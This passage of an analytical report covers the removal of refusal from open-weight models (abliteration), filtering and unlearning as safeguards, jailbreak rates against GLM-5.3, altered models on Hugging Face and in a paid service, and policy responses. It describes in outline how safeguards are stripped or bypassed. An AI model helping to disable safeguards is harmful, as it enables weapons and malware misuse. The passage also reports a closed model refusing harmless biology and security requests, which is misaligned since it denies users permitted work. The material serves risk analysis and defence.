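| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 | 6.5 to 7.1 |
| Filtering tokens | 13 | not tested |
| Confining knowledge to removable weights | not tested | 7.1 |

The advantage of document filtering over unlearning varies a lot between the two experiments, which differed in subject, filter and model size. The factor of more than ten in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore not apply to other models and subjects.

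The newest method makes relearning slower still. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and periodically interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

The barrier may still be low in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and Casper and colleagues think thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand.

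Good training text may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make, even though the material is fairly harmless. More dangerous material could cost more and require rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good the text has to be, and only one person has to collect it. If someone spent $200,000 on restoring the knowledge and 1,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be $200 per person.

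Defenders of filtering can reply that absence doesn't have to be permanent or complete. It only has to make misuse expensive enough that most people fail or give up. This is reasonable, but an attacker will take the cheapest route available:

cost to the attacker = the lowest of (restoring the knowledge, using another model, learning the subject without AI)

If restoring the filtered knowledge costs $50,000 but an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download, filtering adds almost nothing to an attacker's costs. Filtering protects most when the model is the most capable one available, or when other developers filter theirs too.

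### Refusal as friction

If the argument for leaving a dangerous capability out of a model is that doing so makes misuse harder, then it differs from refusal partly in degree. Refusal also makes misuse harder, though much less so. Someone who wants a harmful answer from an ordinary open model has to find a jailbreak, alter the weights or look for an altered copy, and people acting on impulse may not bother.

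The interest in abliterated models shows that many people will take the trouble to get around refusal, but it is hard to say how many give up. The largest models are harder to use this way because they need expensive hardware even after someone else has removed the refusal. Refusal is also useful to people who aren't trying to avoid it, such as a company that builds a customer service system on an open model and wants it to decline dangerous requests.

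Filtering a subject out of the training data does not have to make a model worse at recognising and refusing requests about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without noticeably more refusals of other questions. The model trained on filtered documents did poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

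Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, but it would not help a model answer some medical questions and refuse others. The filtered models were indeed worse at telling two branches of medicine apart.

### Adding partial safeguards together

Casper and colleagues argue that every available safeguard is imperfect but that several together can reduce the risk substantially. *Deep Ignorance* partly supports this. Filtered models could use dangerous information from the prompt, while models with circuit breakers had trouble doing so. Combining filtering with circuit breakers gave better protection against prompts containing worked examples and against direct manipulation of activations.

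How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether the same attacks defeat both. Suppose two safeguards each stop 80% of attempts. If they fail independently, 4% of attempts get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If every attempt that defeats one also defeats the other, 20% get past both, and the second safeguard adds nothing. With open weights, failures are likely to be correlated, because someone who can fine-tune a model can also edit its activations and choose what to put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that no combination of their defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.

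Most tests of tampering have used fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, including deleting weights, merging models, compressing them and training a new model on an old one's output. Researchers have not yet tested whether tamper-resistant defences withstand attackers who use these methods deliberately.

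## Altered models in circulation, and how developers, hosts and governments respond

Someone who wants a model without refusal can use one that others have already altered. People have published thousands of altered open-weight models, and at least one company sells access to altered versions of very large ones.

### How many altered models there are

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's reporting in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In September, Guézennec's *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (2026) counted 8,159 models on the site that carried the word "abliterated".

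These figures count uploads, and people often upload the same altered model several times, compressed to different sizes. A search for one word also misses altered models that carry a different label. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a method that depends less on labels. It mapped how published models derive from one another and from datasets with harmful content, then trained a neural network to recognise uncensored models from their place on this map. In August 2025 it found more than 11,000 uncensored models, altered by any method. That is more than either of the later counts of abliterated models, so the total depends heavily on what a researcher counts as altered.

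Downloads are a better indicator of demand. The developer of one free tool that automates abliteration reports that people have used it to make over 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, though one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly.

### A ten-minute removal

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI security company Alice published an investigation showing how easy it had become to remove refusal from open-weight models. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, said this used to be work for a senior data scientist. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, a journalist used a free tool to remove refusal from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, with no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about biological agents and wrote working malware. An altered version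 of Google's Gemma 3 helped with chemical attacks and card theft, and produced child exploitation content. The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that he had removed refusal from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The investigation is good evidence that removal now takes almost no skill, but a few striking answers are much weaker evidence of how often an altered model gives correct and useful help. Akerman also says that altered models keep their full capabilities, which is too strong, since some edits make a model worse at mathematics.

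### A test on terrorist misuse

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, ran a broader test and published the results in July 2026. It covered 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight and four were closed (their developers keep the weights private). As a worst case, the organisation included altered versions of two open models that anyone could download, alongside their unaltered counterparts.

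The organisation had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and this pilot covered 26 of them. The testers worded requests in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as if from a researcher. Each model had one chance to reply to each request, with no follow-up questions and no jailbreaks. The testers graded nearly 2,500 replies.

The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Many of the others were not very safe either. Across all 27 models, 57% of the replies were full refusals, and another 15% gave a warning and then answered. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

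A common objection to such tests is that people could find the same information with a search engine. The testers therefore ran equivalent web searches and compared each model's answer with what a competent person might find in a similar time. About a third of the replies gave real help beyond the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one such answer. Only two of the 27 had been altered, so at least 13 of the 15 still had their safety training.

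One answer is a low bar, because each model gave about 90 replies on average. The pilot also included too few altered models to show what removing refusal typically does. The organisation cautions that removal may not work on the largest models and can make them perform worse. In July it was not publicly known whether it would work on the newest flagship models.

### A flagship model without refusal

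According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced its flagship model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. It did so because it judged the model to be so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues still got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.

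The Anthropic team also changed the weights using abliteration and other methods. The altered model then failed every test of whether it would refuse ethically dubious requests, according to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that removing refusal cost about $1,200. That is nearly 500 times the cost of altering the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024, but it would hardly deter a criminal group.

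This is more serious than altering an older model because of what GLM-5.3 can do. The table uses figures from Vonk to compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking ability.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
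| Full takeover of a program's control flow in open-source software | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

On the first test, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the second, both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and could benefit commercially if open models are seen as dangerous, so outside confirmation matters. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

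Size still keeps most people from running an altered flagship model at home. Tech Against Terrorism warned in July that this was only a logistical obstacle, and that a company could run such a model and sell access to it. On 31 August, Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 from which it had removed refusal, days after the weights were due out. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, for *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026), that the company's models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

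In October the company added a cheaper service based on a DeepSeek model. Wright notes that TechCrunch reporters got the company's AI to write password-stealing code and help with growing a dangerous pathogen. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, customers can add their own safeguards, but the company had no robust way to check who they are.

A hosted service is easier to control than a downloaded file, and a government can order the company that runs the service to shut it down. But the company can prevent misuse only if it looks at what its customers do, and Abliteration advertises that it does not retain their inputs or the model's outputs.

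### Known and possible harm

Public evidence of harm from altered models is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public mentions people on X who say they used abliterated models to make pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls was advised to try the free abliteration tool. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research reporting that criminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to over 70 deaths, in which AI tools of any kind, not just altered models, gave practical help.

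By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, takes this point from Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and thinks it weakens the case for banning them.

The weight to give a month without a known case depends on whether anyone would have noticed one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how the company spotted and stopped several groups that had used Claude for cyber operations over six months. Nobody monitors models on private hardware in this way, and the victim of an intrusion may never learn which software helped to plan it. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against sudden, spectacular attacks, but very little evidence about fraud or about intrusions that look like any others.

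Open-weight models may help attackers by giving them privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the risk of being watched had limited attackers' use of the best hosted models. He believes GLM-5.2 removed this risk because it is capable enough for long tasks and runs on eight data-centre GPUs.

But in one case that Lawfare describes, the hacker had little need of an altered model. The hacker used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and presented the work as an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Lawfare adds that the hacker could now automate the work equally well with an open model run locally, so better monitoring of hosted services might just lead such attackers to switch to local models.

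Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, worries less about the information altered models provide than about the encouragement they give. Hunter has seen abliterated models respond with cheerful enthusiasm to talk of building a bomb, and fears the effect on someone with no other company. This fits the evidence that erasing refusal leaves the assistant persona mostly intact. The persona's friendly, supportive manner, which suits almost every other conversation, could make such a person more likely to act. Researchers have not measured how often that happens.

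### Testing a model with its refusal already removed

A developer who expects people to remove refusal from its model can remove it first and then decide whether the result is safe enough to publish. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in its study of worst-case risks.

The team switched off refusal in gpt-oss and, as a well-funded attacker might, also trained the model on biology tasks with access to a web browser and on hacking challenges where it could write and run code.

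The team then compared the trained gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. The trained gpt-oss did worse, which suggested that it too was below that level. The team also compared it with open-weight models that people could already download, such as those from DeepSeek and Qwen, and found it at most slightly ahead in biology. Both results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

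Comparing gpt-oss with o3 tests it against a limit that stays the same whatever other developers do. The comparison with other open models tests only whether the release adds to existing risk, so a very dangerous model can pass if an equally dangerous one is already public.

OpenAI could measure only the harms it chose to test for, using the training methods of 2025, so its worst-case estimate can become outdated as those methods improve.

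The Safety Gap Toolkit lets others run a simpler before-and-after test. It measures dangerous knowledge, willingness to answer and the quality of the text. Its case study included models with up to 405 billion parameters.

A simplified calculation shows why the gap between a model's original and altered versions grows with its size. Suppose that a person gets useful help only when the model both answers and is right:

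useful help = share of requests answered × share of answers that are right

A hypothetical small model is right 40% of the time and a large one 70% of the time. Each answers 20% of dangerous questions before its refusal is removed and all of them afterwards. The share of dangerous questions answered correctly rises from 8% to 40% for the small model and from 14% to 70% for the large one. That is an increase of 32 points for the small model and 56 for the large one, although their safety training worked equally well.

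Tech Against Terrorism has called for every developer of a frontier open model to try to remove the model's refusal before release and publish the results. It knew of no major open-weight release with such a test. OpenAI's study is similar, but it measured how dangerous the altered model was rather than how hard the refusal was to remove.

Developers have said fairly little about how they will respond to such results. According to Akerman, Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment on the Financial Times investigation but pointed to its risk framework, under which it does not publish models that pose a "catastrophic" risk without measures to reduce it. If those measures consist of refusal training, they offer little protection, because anyone can edit the model's weights to remove it.

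### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The comparison with models already available rests on the idea of marginal risk, which is the extra harm that a release causes:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is not

The idea makes sense for a single release decision. If an attacker can already download something equally good, withholding one more model protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of it. The idea also keeps people from blaming open models for harm that a search engine or hosted chatbot would have enabled anyway. Evidence that unaltered models often help with dangerous requests also supports this reasoning.

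Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which has to be a model that attackers can use. Most attackers could not use Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had limited access to it, so GLM-5.3 could add risk even though it was only about as good at hacking. They could use GLM-5.2, which scored zero on the test of taking over a program, where GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks. Against that baseline, GLM-5.3 added an ability that no downloadable model had before.

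A deeper problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a scale of dangerous ability, and developers consider a gain of three points too small to matter. Ten releases later, the best open model could score 80. Each developer could rightly say its own model added little, but nobody would have decided that 80 was acceptable. By this reasoning, the next open model to match GLM-5.3 at hacking will have almost no marginal risk.

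Open-weight models are quickly getting better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, on narrow hacking tasks and a closed model from the previous November on longer ones. That puts it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6.

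A fixed limit avoids the problem of the moving baseline, and OpenAI's comparison with o3 was partly a test against such a limit. But once one developer has published a model above the limit, developers who respect it give up the benefits of releasing their own models without preventing the harm. A limit therefore works only if nearly all developers capable of reaching it agree to it or have to obey it.

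The gap between open and closed models also gives defenders time to use the stronger closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers get anything comparable. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the gap shrinks from eight months to five, defenders have three fewer months for this work.

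### What hosts can do

Websites that distribute models can label altered ones, restrict who may download them, or delete them. Hugging Face bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their content to make child abuse material or terrorist propaganda. The clauses that ConductAtlas quotes also restrict content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts that break the rules.

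Rules of this kind fit files made for one harmful purpose, such as a model trained to write malware. They fit an abliterated model badly, because it is a general assistant that will write malware, or almost anything else, on request. This may be why thousands of abliterated models remain on the site. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that models are harder to moderate than other content because they can produce so many different things. The company also argues that openness spreads power and lets more people look for harms.

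When a host deletes models, users can upload them elsewhere. Under pressure from payment companies, the image-generation site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai's users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Weidmann is already preparing for abliterated models to be taken down and wants to keep the tool available if that happens.

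For small models, deleting altered copies would achieve even less than it did for Civitai. Anyone can make a new copy in minutes while the original is online, so a host would have to remove the original too, or persuade code-sharing sites to remove the tools. GitHub, which hosts the free tool, permits code that people could misuse, because such code has educational value and benefits security research. Deletion would still make altered models harder to find for someone who doesn't know the tools exist.

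The use of large models is easier to control, because few people own the hardware to run them. Most users depend on a company that rents out computing power or sells access to the model. Tech Against Terrorism wants such companies to check customers who run altered models at scale. These checks could reach most of the people who can now use large altered models only through a hosted service, but they would not stop a state or a wealthy criminal group with its own hardware.

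### What governments require

In the United States, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives in April 2026. An executive order in June told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of new AI models before release, and the administration introduced it in August. Gizmodo reported in early September that open-source models were exempt and that no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. After the commercial service launched its GLM-5.3 version, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

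Exempting open models from review before release is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can do little about a test result after publishing the model.

Governments test open models, sometimes before the weights are released and sometimes after. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the weights came out. Moonshot AI offered a hosted version of Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. On average it completed 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A hosted period before release gives outsiders time to test a model, but the testers had no power to delay the release of the weights.

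The European Union's AI Act requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A model under a genuinely free and open licence is exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

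A serious evaluation of an open model's systemic risk ought to cover what people can do with the model after removing its refusal. The law applies much less to the people who remove it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

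Removing refusal comes nowhere near that threshold. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and reading text takes about two. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Finding a refusal direction with 500 prompts of 50 tokens each takes about

2 × 70 billion × 25,000 = 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations

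The threshold is about 600 million times higher. A rule based on computing power makes sense for identifying people who have built something substantially new, and it spares small companies that customise models from heavy paperwork. But removing refusal takes very little computing power compared with its effect on the model's safety. Regulators could instead ask whether a modification disables safeguards, although they would then have to deal with people who accidentally weaken refusal while fine-tuning on harmless data. Other laws, such as those against fraud or child abuse material, still apply to what people do with an altered model.

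### The case for openness

The strongest arguments for publishing weights are unrelated to removing refusal. A hospital or government office can run an open model on its own computers without sending private records to an outside company. A country that will never build a leading laboratory can use a capable model under its own laws. Businesses can avoid depending on one supplier. Vonk points out that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model that runs on the user's own machine. Most research on how refusal works has also depended on open weights.

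Tech Against Terrorism calls abliteration an urgent danger but does not oppose open models. It wants more research into building refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would ruin the model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers.

Some people have good reasons to use a model without refusal. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter thinks police could use one to simulate terrorist attacks. Closed models can be poorly suited to this work. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, customers complained that it declined harmless requests about biology and computer security. A co-founder of Abliteration told TechCrunch that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them.

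It is less clear that defenders need refusal removed altogether. In Isaac and Gervais's experiment, training on security examples helped with legitimate security work far more than erasing refusal did. They tested small models, however, and the result may not hold for a flagship model, which refuses more and can do more. SC Media reports that some security firms find altered models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. A developer could also give vetted defenders a more permissive version, as Anthropic did by limiting Mythos Preview to selected users. Small organisations and independent researchers may not be selected, though.

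Weidmann objects to that selection. In his view, a very small group of companies decides what everyone else may ask, and if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently. The concern about concentrated power is reasonable, and publishing weights gives more people access to AI. Access remains uneven, though, because the largest models still need expensive hardware. Most of the people at risk from an altered model's misuse also did not choose to run it.
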